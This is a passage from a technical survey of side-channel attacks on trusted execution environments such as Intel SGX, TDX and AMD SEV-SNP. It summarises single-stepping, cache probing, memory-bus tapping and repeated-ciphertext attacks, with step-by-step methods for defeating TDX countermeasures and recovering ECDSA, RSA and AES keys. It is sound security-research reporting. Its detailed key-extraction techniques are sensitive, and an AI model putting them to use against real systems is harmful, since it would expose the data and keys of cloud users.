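of different addresses. That is more than a page, but the addresses are scattered, and an attacker who knows where the victim's code is can rule out most of them. From one decryption, Wang and colleagues recovered a 403-bit ElGamal key, used for public-key encryption, with an error rate of 2.3%.

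Researchers then combined the cache channel with a second channel in the DRAM. A memory chip keeps the row it used last in a buffer, and reading from that row again is faster than opening another one. An attacker's enclave can place data in the same row as the victim's and time its own reads to learn whether the victim used it. But a row typically holds 8 KB, and most of the victim's accesses never reach DRAM because the caches serve them.

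Prime+Probe solves both problems. The attacker repeatedly evicts the target cache line, so the victim must fetch it from DRAM while its other data stays cached. Activity in the DRAM row then probably means that the victim used that line. In a test on an algebra program, the attackers detected only 14.6% of the times it took a certain branch, with fewer than 1% false positives. The program ran just 2% slower. That detection rate may be enough for an operation that repeats many times, but not for a document that the enclave processes once.

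### One instruction at a time

Single-stepping gives the attacker much finer control over time. SGX-Step, an open-source framework first released in 2017, made it practical on SGX. Van Bulck and Piessens describe in *SGX-Step* how the framework uses page faults and timer interrupts to run the attacker's code between an enclave's instructions. The host sets a timer to go off just after the enclave resumes, so that only one instruction can finish, and repeats this for the next.

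The timer has to be accurate, because an interrupt that comes too late lets several instructions run. *TDXdown* (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024) explains that attackers first empty the TLB, which slows the next instruction and gives the interrupt more time to hit it. Attackers also set the timer slightly early. Sometimes the program then makes no progress, but the attacker can detect this and leave the attempt out of the count.

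Instruction counting, the basis of the 2020 CopyCat attack on SGX, uses these steps to distinguish paths through code on a single page. Suppose a key bit selects one of two branches on page 7, each with three instructions and one write to page 12. The page trace is the same for both. But if one branch writes in its first instruction and the other in its third, the host sees the access to page 12 after one step or after three, and learns the bit. Making the branches equally long is therefore not enough to protect the key.

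Counting instructions doesn't reveal which table entry a program reads if the whole table is on one page. An attacker needs a cache attack for that. Single-stepping makes cache attacks more precise, because the attacker can check the cache after every instruction instead of after thousands. Single-stepping doesn't help against a program whose instructions and memory addresses are the same for every secret.

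Intel later added AEX-Notify to SGX so that an enclave can respond after an interrupt has stopped it. AMD's confidential virtual machines are also vulnerable to single-stepping. Wilke demonstrated it on SEV-SNP and published a framework for it.

### TDX's countermeasure and its failures

Intel built a countermeasure against single-stepping into TDX. When an interrupt stops a guest, control goes first to the TDX Module, which tries to detect whether the hypervisor is single-stepping. It treats the interrupt as normal if the guest's position in the code has advanced by more than twice the length of the longest possible instruction, or if at least 4,096 processor clock ticks have passed since the guest resumed. Otherwise, it blocks further interrupts and lets the guest execute a random 1 to 32 more instructions before returning control to the hypervisor. This hides the guest's exact progress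 from the hypervisor.

Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth got past the check by slowing down the processor. The clock ticks at a constant rate, but the hypervisor can change the speed of the core on which the guest runs. Their processor had a base frequency of 2,800 MHz, and they reduced the core to 800 MHz. If the clock ticks at the base frequency, 4,096 ticks then last only

4,096 × 800 / 2,800 ≈ 1,170

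core cycles. Entering the guest, executing one instruction and leaving again took longer than that, so the module treated every step as normal. In a test of 1.26 million instructions, the attackers never skipped one. In 0.8% of the steps the guest made no progress, and a cache probe of its code page identified all of these.

A second attack, called StumbleStepping, exploits the countermeasure itself. To execute the extra instructions, the module single-steps the guest, and each time it enters the guest it accesses a data structure in memory. The hypervisor can't read this structure, but it knows the address and can detect the accesses through the cache from another core. Two accesses correspond to one instruction, so the hypervisor can count the instructions even though the module chose the number at random. However, it can't stop the guest at an exact point, and the count becomes noisier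 as the program runs longer. At about 200 instructions, a single measurement could not always detect a difference of two instructions, but averaging over repeated runs could.

The researchers used the two attacks to steal signing keys for ECDSA, another signature scheme in which every signature needs a fresh secret number, which must be smaller than a fixed limit. OpenSSL and wolfSSL, two widely used cryptographic libraries, generated a longer random number, divided it by the limit and kept the remainder. Their division code estimated the result from the leading digits and, if the estimate was too high, reduced it in a short loop. The number of passes through the loop revealed something about the leading bits of the secret number.

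The size of the leak depended on the elliptic curve, the mathematical object on which the signature is based. For one curve, secp160r1, the most informative outcome revealed 15 bits of the signature's secret number, but it occurred in only about 1.5 of every 100,000 wolfSSL signatures. Given enough signatures with partly known secret numbers, an attacker can calculate the long-term key. Earlier researchers had noticed this leak and considered it negligible. wolfSSL fixed it in version 5.6.6, and OpenSSL acknowledged it and began work on a fix.

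In *TDXDown* (2024), a security announcement, Intel accepted that the first attack defeated the purpose of the countermeasure, which it described as an additional layer of defence. It repaired the check in version 1.5.06 of the TDX Module. But Wilke and colleagues report that Intel would not change the module to prevent the second attack, instruction counting, and referred developers to its guidance on secure programming.

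The repaired countermeasure stopped all the single-stepping attacks known at the time, but Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues found a new one in *TDXploit* (2025). They used their own confidential virtual machine to recover the countermeasure's internal state, which let them predict its randomized behavior and manipulate it. They could then single-step with more than 99.99% accuracy, higher than without the countermeasure.

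Their attack takes 3.7 milliseconds per step, so stepping through a million instructions would take about an hour. An attacker would have to find the sensitive part of a program first, for example with a page trace, and step only through that. Rauscher and colleagues could also make the guest execute several instructions at once, which helps skip unimportant code. They tested the attack on OpenSSL's ECDSA.

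Attackers may be able to count a program's operations without stepping through it. Rauscher, Weissteiner and Gruss (2026), in *TELESCOPE*, used a performance counter that leaks the number of micro-operations (the small steps that make up an instruction) a TDX guest has executed. They recovered a 2,048-bit RSA private key from a guest running the cryptographic library Mbed TLS, with less than one bit of error on average.

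### Probing a guest's cache lines

TDX blocks the hypervisor from reading a guest's memory, but the time a read attempt takes can reveal which cache lines the guest has recently used. Part of the physical address selects the encryption key, so the hypervisor can request a guest's memory location under a different key. The reply contains no guest data, but the processor doesn't cache one location under two keys at once. If the guest has recently used that cache line, the processor has to remove the guest's copy first, which makes the request slower.

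Hornetz and colleagues measured this delay on three generations of Intel server processors and call the method Load+Probe. A request took about 350 clock cycles if the guest had not used the line. On the newest processor, it took over 150 cycles longer if the guest had read the line. It took longer still if the guest had written to the line, probably because the processor must then save the changed data to memory. This difference lets the hypervisor distinguish reads from writes. Load+Probe also works from any core and, unlike Prime+Probe, responds only to the exact line the attacker targets.

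The researchers found three ways to detect the guest's memory accesses without measuring time. The first uses performance counters, which record an internal operation that occurs when the hypervisor's request conflicts with the guest's cached line. In the second, TSX-Probe, the hypervisor makes the request inside a hardware transaction, which the processor cancels if there is a conflict. Both require the hypervisor to run on the same core as the guest, which it already does when it handles a page fault. In the third, MWAIT-Probe, the hypervisor uses an instruction that puts a core to sleep until another core accesses a chosen location in the guest's memory. The hypervisor learns of the access when the core wakes up.

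For the first three methods, Hornetz and colleagues combine cache probing with their page-tracking method, SEPTrace. The hypervisor lets the guest access a page and waits until the guest moves on to another watched page. It then checks which of the first page's 64 cache lines the guest has used. If the wait is too long, other data may push those lines out of the cache, so the attacker tries to pick a second page that the guest will access soon after the first.

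### Four probes on AES

To compare the four methods, Hornetz and colleagues attacked a version of AES in OpenSSL that uses lookup tables. OpenSSL disables this version by default because it is known to leak, but researchers often use it as a benchmark. OpenSSL's AES leaked nothing in Shinde and colleagues' page-fault tests, but a cache-line attacker can see memory accesses in finer detail. The table in this test has 256 4-byte entries, which fill 16 cache lines with 16 entries each.

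As in Libgcrypt's AES, the first-round table index is *p* ⊕ *k*, the XOR of a plaintext byte *p* and a key byte *k*. The attacker chooses *p* and tries to observe the cache line number,

⌊(*p* ⊕ *k*)/16⌋,

which reveals the upper four bits of *k*. For example, if *p* is 0 and the program uses line 11, *k* must be between 176 and 191. The lower four bits stay hidden, because all 16 of those values lead to the same line.

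One encryption isn't enough, because later rounds use the same table and touch many of its other lines. The attacker therefore repeats the encryption with the same *p* and different values for the rest of the plaintext. The program uses the line that belongs to *p* every time and each of the others only some of the time. Hornetz and colleagues ran the attack 1,000 times with each method, using the following number of encryptions for every value of *p*:

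| Method | Encryptions per value of *p* | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Load+Probe, timed | 2,000 | 99.4% | 1.84 s |
| Load+Probe, performance counter | 100 | 100% | 0.170 s |
| TSX-Probe | 100 | 100% | 0.089 s |
| MWAIT-Probe | 5,000 | 97.7% | 0.239 s |

Changes in processor speed can distort the timed version, but they don't affect the performance counter or the transaction. MWAIT-Probe is less reliable because unrelated interrupts can also wake the core. But it causes no page faults, so it is harder to notice and takes little time per encryption. It occupied 16 cores to watch all 16 lines at once. All four tests assumed the attacker already knew where the table was in physical memory, and success meant recovering only part of the first key byte.

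Rauscher and colleagues recovered a complete AES key from a TDX guest, using 8,986 encryptions. They found that the instruction for removing data from the cache also works on a guest's memory, and that its running time depends on whether the guest's data was cached. With this and single-stepping, they extracted the secret that authenticator apps use to generate time-based one-time passwords from a single run. Hornetz and colleagues also needed only one trace per prompt when they applied their cache probes to a language model's tokenizer.

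The table below compares these channels with page faults. The platforms are those on which researchers have demonstrated each channel.

| Channel | Granularity | Noise | Faults or interrupts | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page faults | 4 KB | almost none | one fault per watched page visit | SGX, SEV-SNP, TDX |
| Accessed and dirty flags | 4 KB | low, but order within a set is lost | none for a first visit; interrupts or hyper-threading for repeats | SGX |
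| Accessed flags with timing | 4 KB, plus time between visits | moderate | few interrupts | SGX |
| Cached page-table entries | 32 KB | some false positives | none for a first visit; interrupts for repeats | SGX |
| Prime+Probe on the third-level cache | 16 KB of scattered addresses in the SGX test | moderate | none | SGX, SEV, TDX |
| Cache and DRAM row combined | 64 bytes | high; many missed accesses | none | SGX |
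| Single-stepping | one instruction | very low | at least one interrupt per instruction | SGX, SEV-SNP, TDX |
| StumbleStepping | number of instructions | grows with length of run | repeated interrupts | TDX |
| Load+Probe, timed | 64 bytes | low to moderate | none for the probe; page faults when combined with SEPTrace | TDX |
| Load+Probe with performance counter, or TSX-Probe | 64 bytes | almost none | page faults when combined with SEPTrace | TDX |
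| MWAIT-Probe | 64 bytes | moderate | no page faults | TDX |

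## Reading addresses from the memory bus

A person with physical access to a computer can read memory addresses from the wires between the processor and its memory modules. Enclaves encrypt the data on this memory bus, but not the commands and addresses, because ordinary modules can only use those unencrypted. The commands and addresses travel on a separate set of lines called the address bus. A few research designs encrypt addresses too, but they need memory with its own processing logic.

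Researchers suspected for years that this exposure was dangerous. Lee, Jung and colleagues cite a 2013 suggestion by Maas and colleagues that someone who recorded a database server's memory accesses could tell apart two queries on the same data. Their own attack, Membuster, recovered the words that programs were processing inside an SGX enclave.

### From bus signals to words

An attacker has to reconstruct the program's addresses from the signals on the bus. A memory module consists of banks, and each bank is a grid of rows and columns. Before the processor reads or writes data in a row, it sends an "activate" command that copies the row into the bank's buffer. The read and write commands that follow give the bank and the column but not the row, so the attacker has to keep track of which row is open in each bank.

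The module in the experiment had 16 banks with 65,536 rows each, and a row held 8 KB, or 128 cache lines:

16 × 65,536 × 128 × 64 bytes = 8 GB.

An attacker can therefore use a read command and the latest activation in the same bank to identify one cache line out of 2<sup>27</sup>, about 134 million. Larger modules can have several sets of chips, called ranks, in which case the attacker also needs to know the rank.

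The attacker must then convert this location into a physical address. The memory controller spreads neighbouring addresses over different banks so that it can use them in parallel, and Intel does not publish the formula. *DRAMA* (2015), by Pessl, Gruss and colleagues, had already described two ways to recover such formulas, one by probing the memory bus and one entirely in software, and Lee and colleagues used the first. They ran a test program in an enclave that fetched every cache line of the enclave memory from DRAM many times, so that its accesses stood out from other traffic. They then worked out the formula for their processor, an Intel i5-8400, by comparing the bits of the physical address with the resulting bank, row and column. An attacker has to repeat this for each processor model.

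The attacker then uses the host's page mappings to convert physical addresses into the program's virtual ones. Intel's standard SGX driver, the part of the operating system that manages enclave memory, does not disclose these mappings. But the host controls the driver, so Lee and colleagues modified it to log each mapping and the time it was made. To align the log with the bus trace, they looked for moments when the system moved a page into or out of enclave memory, because copying a page produces a long run of consecutive addresses.

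Suppose the trace shows that row 500 in bank 3 was activated and then block 17 of that row was read. The recovered formula might convert this location to line 36 of physical page 9,000. If the driver's log shows that physical page 9,000 held page 1 of a table then, the program read line 36 of the table's page 1. With 64-byte entries, that is entry 100, as in the earlier single-lookup example.

The meaning of entry 100 depends on the program. Lee and colleagues chose two programs that look up words in large hash tables. One was Hunspell, the spelling checker that Xu and colleagues had attacked with page faults in 2015. An attacker watching the bus can see the cache line of each record that Hunspell reads in a chain of words, rather than inferring the record from a sequence of pages.

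The other program was Memcached, which keeps frequently used data in memory for quick retrieval. It applies a public hash function to each search key to find which position in a table to read. Lee and colleagues imagine a mail server that uses Memcached, inside an enclave, to index the words in people's emails. The attacker sends the victim an email containing a known word and notes which address Memcached accesses, which reveals where the table begins. The attacker can then calculate the address for every common word and use these addresses to recognise the words in other emails. If several words share a position, the attacker picks the most common one.

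### What the caches hide

Only requests that miss every cache reach the bus. The last-level cache, the largest and the last before DRAM, holds between 4 and 64 MB on the processors that Lee and colleagues considered. Hunspell's whole dictionary takes 5,604 KB, so it would fit in the 9 MB cache of their test machine. After the first lookup of a word, the attacker might not see later lookups of it.

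An attacker who switched off all caching would slow the program so much that the victim would probably notice, and the usual ways of switching it off for a chosen range of memory don't work on enclave memory. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for ways to push only the useful data out of the cache. They call an address "critical" if accesses to it help reveal the secret.

Swapping was one obstacle to reading addresses from the bus. The processor had at most 93.5 MB of usable enclave memory, and when the enclaves needed more, the operating system moved pages out to ordinary memory and back. Each move brings the page's contents into the caches, which can then serve the program's next accesses without those accesses appearing on the bus. Lee and colleagues changed the driver so that it never swaps out critical pages, a technique they call critical page whitelisting. Whitelisting also keeps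 the page mappings constant, which makes the trace easier to translate.

The researchers also tried to displace the victim's data from the cache, as in Prime+Probe, by running programs on other processor cores that read large amounts of memory. But one such program read only 100 to 200 MB per second and needed about 100 milliseconds to refill the whole cache. This was too slow to displace the data between lookups, because Hunspell looked up a new word about every 2,000 cycles of the memory clock, which is a microsecond or two.

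The most important technique, cache squeezing, makes the victim's own data compete for a small part of the cache. The cache is divided into groups of slots called sets, and a line's physical address determines which set it can go into. The test machine's last-level cache had six slices with 2,048 sets each, so 11 bits of the address select the set. Six of these bits give the line's position within its page, and the host can't change them. The other five are part of the physical page number, which the host controls because it chooses the enclave's physical pages.

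This divides the physical pages into 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 groups, and pages from different groups never compete for the same sets. Each group contains

93.5 MB / (4 KB × 32) = 748 pages

of enclave memory, or 2,992 KB. Hunspell's dictionary therefore fits into two groups, and the modified driver puts it there. The dictionary can then use only 2/32 of the cache, which is 576 KB, about a tenth of its size. As Hunspell looks up different words, each new record pushes older ones out, and later lookups of those words reach the bus again.

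Cache squeezing does not interrupt the victim or require another program to run beside it. Dividing the cache between programs, a common defence against Prime+Probe, doesn't prevent it, because the enclave's own data displaces other data from the same enclave. Lee and colleagues point out that such a division could even help the attacker by giving the enclave less cache. An enclave could try to detect squeezing by timing its own memory accesses, but it has no access to its physical addresses and could not distinguish a deliberate arrangement of them from an accidental one.

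Squeezing also makes it practical to fill the cache from other cores, because the attacker only has to displace data in the sets that the critical pages use, which takes a few milliseconds at most. Squeezing works less well on programs with little critical data. Memcached had only 2 MB, so Lee and colleagues filled the rest of the group with 248 other pages that the program used often.

### Recovering words from an incomplete trace

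Even with these techniques, the trace is missing many accesses and has no markers between words. A page-fault attacker can tell when a lookup begins and ends from visits to code pages. This rarely works on the bus, because the program runs the same code so often that it stays in the cache.

Lee and colleagues instead prepare a reference list by running a modified Hunspell with the same public dictionary on their own machine and recording which addresses it reads for each word. In the victim's trace, they first look for the point where Hunspell loads the dictionary. The addresses rise steadily there because Hunspell creates the records in order. The accesses that follow come from checking the document.

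They then compare these accesses with the reference list and accept partial matches. Suppose a chain contains "apple", "river" and "stone", in that order. Checking "stone" reads all three records. If only the record for "stone" appears on the bus, the word was "stone", because checking either of the other words would have stopped before that record. If only the record for "apple" appears, all three words remain possible. The matching method therefore gives more weight to records near the end of a chain, and it favors words with more of their expected accesses present.

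When a program reads a cache line, the processor often fetches a neighbouring line in advance, and that request may reach the bus even if the original line was cached. Lee and colleagues therefore also count accesses up to 64 bytes before or after a record as evidence that the program read it. This helped most when few other accesses were visible, but the improvement was small.

### Measurements on the test machine

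The test machine had an i5-8400 desktop processor and a single 8 GB DDR4 module. An interposer copied the module's command and address signals to an analyser belonging to the memory manufacturer SK Hynix. At a memory clock of 1,066 MHz and 32 bits per cycle, the analyser had to record 3.97 GiB per second. Its 64 GiB of storage could hold about 16 seconds of signals, and each experiment took only a few seconds.

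Such equipment was expensive at the time. Lee and colleagues found comparable analysers for rent at $6,500 and $8,000 a month, and one for sale at $170,000. They argue that a strongly motivated attacker could afford this, and that simulating the attack first would shorten the rental.

They tested Hunspell on a list of 10,000 words without repetition and on *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. For Memcached, they used a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron, which contains about 7,000 different words, and tried to recover about 1,000 words from randomly selected messages. All results below are from the SGX machine. The running times for Hunspell are the highest that Lee and colleagues report for each technique.

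| Program and text | Technique | Words recovered | Running time compared with normal |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hunspell, words without repetition | none | 44% | 1.00× |
| Hunspell, words without repetition | squeezing | 96% | up to 1.21× |
| Hunspell, *Wizard of Oz* | squeezing | at most 21% | up to 1.21× |
| Hunspell, *Wizard of Oz* | squeezing and filling the cache | 85% | up to 1.36× |
| Memcached, emails | none | 34.1% | 1.00× |
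| Memcached, emails | squeezing | 82.1% | 0.92× |

The low figure for the novel shows how much repetition protects a text. Each distinct word occurs 15.5 times on average. Lee and colleagues recovered an average of about 0.3 occurrences per word without squeezing and about 2.6 with it. They also had to fill the cache from other cores to recover most of the book. Common words such as "the" were the hardest to see, and excluding 179 of them raised the recovery rate from 85% to 95%. An attacker may not mind missing these words, because rarer ones usually matter more.

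Memcached ran faster under attack than without it because the modified driver kept Memcached's hash table permanently in enclave memory, which saved the time otherwise spent swapping. An enclave that monitors itself for slowdowns would therefore not detect this attack.

There are several reasons to treat the recovery rates with caution. Lee and colleagues had limited access to the analyser and ran each setting only once, so nobody knows how much the results vary. For Hunspell, their method produced several highly ranked readings of the trace, and they reported the one closest to the actual document. A real attacker wouldn't have the document and would have to choose by other means, such as grammar or word frequencies. Lee and colleagues also replaced words missing from the dictionary with similar ones and switched off Hunspell's handling of prefixes and suffixes. Xu and colleagues used page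 faults to identify 89% of the same book without simplifying the text in this way, so the 85% recovered from the bus doesn't show that the two attacks are equally accurate.

The Memcached result is less open to these objections because the attacker chooses the most common word at each position, which requires no knowledge of the email. But the test was small, and Lee and colleagues assumed the attacker had already located the table and linked its positions to words.

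### Bus traces and page-fault traces

Lee and colleagues also simulated a page-fault attack on Memcached. They took a complete record of its memory accesses, including those the caches would hide, and removed the lowest 12 bits of every address. They then chose the most common word for each page. This recovered only 29% of the words, nearly all of them ones like "the" and "of", and they could not make sense of the text.

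This is because the table filled about 500 pages, so each page would hold about 14 of the 7,000 words if they were spread evenly. The same 2 MB contains 32,768 cache lines, nearly five for every word, so a line will usually identify the word. Even with many gaps, a record of cache lines was therefore far more useful here than a complete record of pages. A better page-fault attacker might use neighbouring words to choose among the 14 candidates, but the simulation did not include this.

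Page-table attacks work better against some programs. Xu and colleagues, and later Shinde and colleagues, used them to extract secrets from programs that run different code for different inputs. A bus attacker would miss most of these code accesses, because the code stays in the cache. For example, an old version of the encryption program GnuPG leaks its private keys through the sequence of code addresses. Lee and colleagues expect Membuster to have difficulty with it, even if the attacker tries to push the code out of the cache. Writes are also hard for a bus attacker to use, because the processor keeps changed data in the cache and sends it to memory at an unpredictable later time.

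| | Page faults | Memory bus |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest unit visible | 4,096 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Missing accesses | none at page level on the watched pages | all accesses that the caches serve |
| Effect on the victim | a fault for each visit to a watched page | no faults or interrupts, but more cache misses |
| Running time of Hunspell | 25× without SGX hardware, 1,215× in a later test on SGX | up to 1.36× |
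| Access needed | control of the host | physical access, plus control of the host for squeezing |
| Most suitable targets | code that depends on a secret, tables that span many pages | lookups in large tables |

Lee and colleagues describe the bus channel as free of noise, because the attacker can discard every access outside the victim's critical pages. The remaining requests are real, although some are for cache lines that the processor fetches in advance. The memory controller may also reorder requests, but only within tens of clock cycles. The useful accesses in these programs were at least hundreds of instructions apart, so they stayed in order.

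Because the attack causes no faults or interrupts, defences that hide or count them, such as T-SGX and Déjà Vu, don't stop it. But the attacker needs more access to the machine. In all the experiments, the attacker had both the interposer and a modified driver. Even the experiments without squeezing used the driver, which supplied the page mappings. It is unknown how much an attacker with only the interposer could recover. Lee and colleagues recommend that cloud companies give physical access and administrative privileges to different people.

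### Larger caches, DDR5 and TDX

Server processors have larger caches than the i5-8400, and Lee and colleagues studied the effect of cache size only in simulation. They kept 2,048 sets and increased the number of slots in each. With squeezing and filling combined, they obtained these recovery rates:

| Simulated cache | Slots per set | Hunspell, words without repetition | Memcached |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
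| 8 MB | 64 | 83% | 88% |
| 32 MB | 256 | 77% | 40% |

They consider this harder for the attacker than a real cache of the same size, which would have more slices and only 4 to 16 slots per set. But a group of pages gets 1/32 of the cache either way (1 MB out of 32 MB), so the simulation may be closer to reality than they suggest. Memcached is affected more because it has less data to displace its own table from the cache.

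Newer servers make another part of the attack easier. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that Intel changed its memory encryption to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. With more physical pages to choose from, a host could probably put a whole dictionary into one group instead of two and would rarely need to swap pages.

Chuang and colleagues also showed that an attacker can tap DDR5, the current generation of server memory. They observed memory traffic on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000, so the high price of the 2020 equipment is no longer much protection. Intel's security announcement about the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists the fourth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6. However, Chuang and colleagues looked for repeated ciphertext on the data lines and did not reconstruct access patterns.

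The number of memory channels is a bigger problem for an address attack. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX and TDX on these servers, which gives 16 DDR5 channels, and the interposer covered only one. Chuang and colleagues worked out how addresses map to channels and moved the few memory locations they needed to the channel they could see. They also emptied the caches repeatedly so that the processor had to fetch the data from DRAM. Moving data to one channel might not be enough for a large table. *UncoreBleed* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Xeons can send neighbouring 256-byte blocks of the same page to different memory controllers. A single interposer would then miss much of the table, and the attacker would have to add more interposers or accept the gaps. Lee and colleagues thought several traces could be combined by their timestamps but did not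 try it.

Nobody appears to have published another attack since Membuster that recovers an enclave's secrets from addresses tapped on the memory bus, whether on DDR4, DDR5 or TDX. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes *TEE.fail* and Battering RAM, a 2025 attack in which an interposer makes several addresses lead to the same memory location. Neither attack gets its information from the victim's access pattern.

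The most similar later experiment needs no interposer. Intel switches off a processor core's performance counters while the core runs an enclave, but Chen and colleagues found that counters in the shared parts of the chip keep working. One type counts requests sent to memory and can be restricted to a single 64-byte line. It is available on all three generations of SGX-capable Xeons they tested, although Intel's manuals describe it incorrectly or omit it. A processor has four of these counters, each for a different part of memory, so the host can watch up to four lines at once.

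Chen and colleagues changed one address bit at a time to find out which counter covers which address. If changing bit 8 or bit 17 alone moved the request to another counter, but changing both left it at the original one, the hardware had to be combining the two bits with XOR. They recovered the complete rule by testing the bits in pairs. The same reasoning can recover many of the formulas that memory controllers use to distribute addresses among banks.

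Chen and colleagues solved the cache problem by disabling caching on the core that ran the enclave, which Lee and colleagues had avoided. Instructions then took about 1,200 times as long, or 2,500 to 3,600 times with other ways of slowing the core. This gave the host time to read the counters, which it could do every 650 nanoseconds. Disabling caching also exposed the frequently used code that Membuster can't detect. The researchers reconstructed the outlines of pictures from the code path in libjpeg. They also recovered RSA private exponents of 64, 128 and 256 bits without error in three runs each, although the enclave used TLBlur, a recent defence against page tracking. Real RSA keys are much longer, usually 2,048 bits or more.

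This attack caused no page faults or interrupts, but a victim who measured time would almost certainly notice a slowdown of more than a thousandfold. Four cache lines are also far too few to follow lookups in a dictionary that spans tens of thousands of cache lines. Still, the experiment shows that caches do not reliably hide memory accesses on server processors, and an attacker with an interposer could disable them in the same way.

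Chen and colleagues confirmed that the counter responds to a protected guest's memory accesses on TDX, but left a full attack to future work. The hypervisor knows which physical page backs each guest page and could probably arrange the pages for cache squeezing. It would need a map of the guest's memory, like the one Hornetz and colleagues built, to learn what each page holds. All the steps of a bus attack on TDX therefore seem feasible, but no one has measured the attack's recovery rate on a real server.

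## Reading repeated ciphertext from the memory bus

An interposer can record the signals on a memory module's data lines as well as its address lines. The processor encrypts the data it sends, but on current servers the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An attacker who records the data lines can see when a value recurs at an address, and if they know the value in one instance, they can identify it in the others.

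In Membuster, Lee and colleagues learned which memory locations a program accessed. This reveals a secret only if the secret affects which locations the program accesses. Repeated ciphertext reveals a secret that affects the values a program stores, even if the program always stores them in the same place. Making a program oblivious, so that its memory access pattern doesn't depend on secrets, therefore stops attacks like Membuster but not attacks that use repeated ciphertext.

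### Why Intel gave up the version numbers

The original SGX design prevented this by giving each memory block a version number. The processor changed the number at each write and used it in the encryption, so writing the same value again produced different ciphertext. *Obelix* (2025), a paper on software defences for enclaves, explains that this method was practical because SGX protected only a small amount of memory, and that the method does not scale to virtual machines with many gigabytes.

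*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) describes how programs that used a lot of enclave memory slowed down because the processor had to fetch parts of the tree that protected the version numbers. Extending the tree would have made this worse, since each new level multiplies the protected memory by eight but takes up more memory and requires more reads. Adding storage on the chip increases the protected memory only in proportion to the storage added.

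An Intel support article, last reviewed in June 2026, gives 256 MB as the limit for Xeon processors before the third generation and 512 GB per socket for the largest later models. (Chuang and colleagues put the old limit at 512 MB.) That is an increase of

512 GB / 256 MB = 2,048 times.

With the same storage on the chip, the tree would have needed four more levels, since three would let it cover only 8<sup>3</sup> = 512 times as much memory, and four would let it cover 8<sup>4</sup> = 4,096 times as much. Intel instead removed the tree and the version numbers and switched to AES-XTS, which adds only a small delay to each memory access. A server with two sockets can now protect 1 TB.

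AES-XTS encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes, four to a cache line. In simplified form, the ciphertext of a block *P* is

*C* = *E<sub>K</sub>*(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*,

where *E<sub>K</sub>* is AES with a secret key *K*, and *T* is a value that the processor derives from the block's physical address with another secret key. Two equal blocks at different addresses have different values of *T*, so their ciphertexts differ. But at any one address *K* and *T* stay the same, so *C* changes only if *P* does. AMD's SEV uses a closely related method.

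Intel added other safeguards against hostile software. Each line of memory has an extra bit that marks it as enclave data, and ordinary software that reads such a line gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. When the server starts, trusted firmware checks that no two enclave addresses map to the same memory location. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the new design still protects against software attacks, and they acknowledge the limits of its protection against physical attackers that Intel's 2026 technical paper describes.

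Intel protects the exposed link between two processors in the same server more strongly than it protects memory, using counters, integrity checks and replay protection. This probably adds much less overhead on the link, because the two processors can count messages and don't have to store a number for every block of memory.

### A dictionary for one address

Suppose an enclave checks medical records and writes each result, "positive" or "negative", to the same 16-byte block, with zeros in the unused space. An attacker who records five writes to that block might see the ciphertexts

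A, A, B, A, B.

The attacker knows that the first, second and fourth results are the same. If the first record was their own and they know it was negative, then A means "negative" and B must mean "positive". They can then read all five results and every later one without knowing anything about the key.

The more values the block can take, the more known examples the attacker needs. The resulting dictionary of ciphertexts and their meanings is valid only for one block at one address, and only until the key changes. Intel derives the main memory key partly from a value that changes at every restart.

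A dictionary is practical only when the block takes few values. A block of 16 random bytes has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, so the attacker would almost never see the same one twice. Any other data in the block must also repeat. If the program stored a running count in the same block as each medical result, the block would change at every write even when the result was the same.

Some programs leak secrets even if the attacker has no dictionary. *Cipherfix* (2022) gives the example of a conditional swap, a common step in cryptographic code that exchanges two values only if a secret bit is 1. To hide the bit, careful programmers have the program write to both locations either way. But if the bit is 0, the program writes back the old values and the ciphertext doesn't change. The attacker can therefore learn the bit by comparing the ciphertext before and after the step.

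### Breaking constant-time signatures

Constant-time code, the usual protection against side channels, performs the same operations and accesses the same addresses for every secret. *Obelix* describes it as particularly vulnerable to ciphertext attacks. Such code repeatedly writes different secret-dependent values to the same location, which gives the attacker a series of ciphertexts to compare.

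The signature scheme ECDSA shows how this exposes a key. The program multiplies a public point *G* on an elliptic curve by the signature's secret number *k*. To do this quickly, it can split *k* into digits of *w* bits and prepare a table of the multiples 0*G*, 1*G*, 2*G* and so on up to (2<sup>*w*</sup> − 1)*G*. For each digit *d*, starting with the highest, it then updates a running result *Q*:

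*R* = *dG*,  *Q* ← 2<sup>*w*</sup>*Q* + *R*.

A program that read only entry *d* of the table would reveal the digit through the address it read. Constant-time code can avoid this by reading the whole table every time and keeping only the entry it needs, so an attacker who watches addresses learns nothing about *d*. But the program still has to store the chosen entry *R*, and if it always uses the same location, the ciphertext there depends on *d*.

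If *w* is 4, *R* has only 16 possible values, all of them multiples of a public point. An attacker with a dictionary for them can read off each digit, and 64 digits make up a 256-bit *k*. The private key *x* then follows from a single signature (*r*, *s*) on a message with hash *h*:

*x* = *r*<sup>−1</sup>(*sk* − *h*) mod *n*,

where *n* is a public constant of the curve. Chuang and colleagues used this kind of table attack to extract an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation.

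The attacker has to build the dictionary for the address where the program stores *R*. SGX makes this easier because, as Johnson and colleagues explain, it encrypts all enclaves on a machine with the same key. The host also chooses each enclave's physical pages. An attacker could therefore run their own enclave on the same physical page, have it write known values, and record the ciphertexts.

### CipherLeaks and AMD's answer

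The first attacks of this kind needed no interposer, because AMD's SEV used deterministic encryption and let the hypervisor read a guest's encrypted memory. CipherLeaks, published in 2021, exploited this in one region of a guest's memory, and a later paper extended the method to any region. According to *Cipherfix*, both attacks extracted keys from constant-time cryptographic code in SEV-SNP virtual machines. SEV-SNP prevents the hypervisor from changing guest memory, but these attacks only had to read it.

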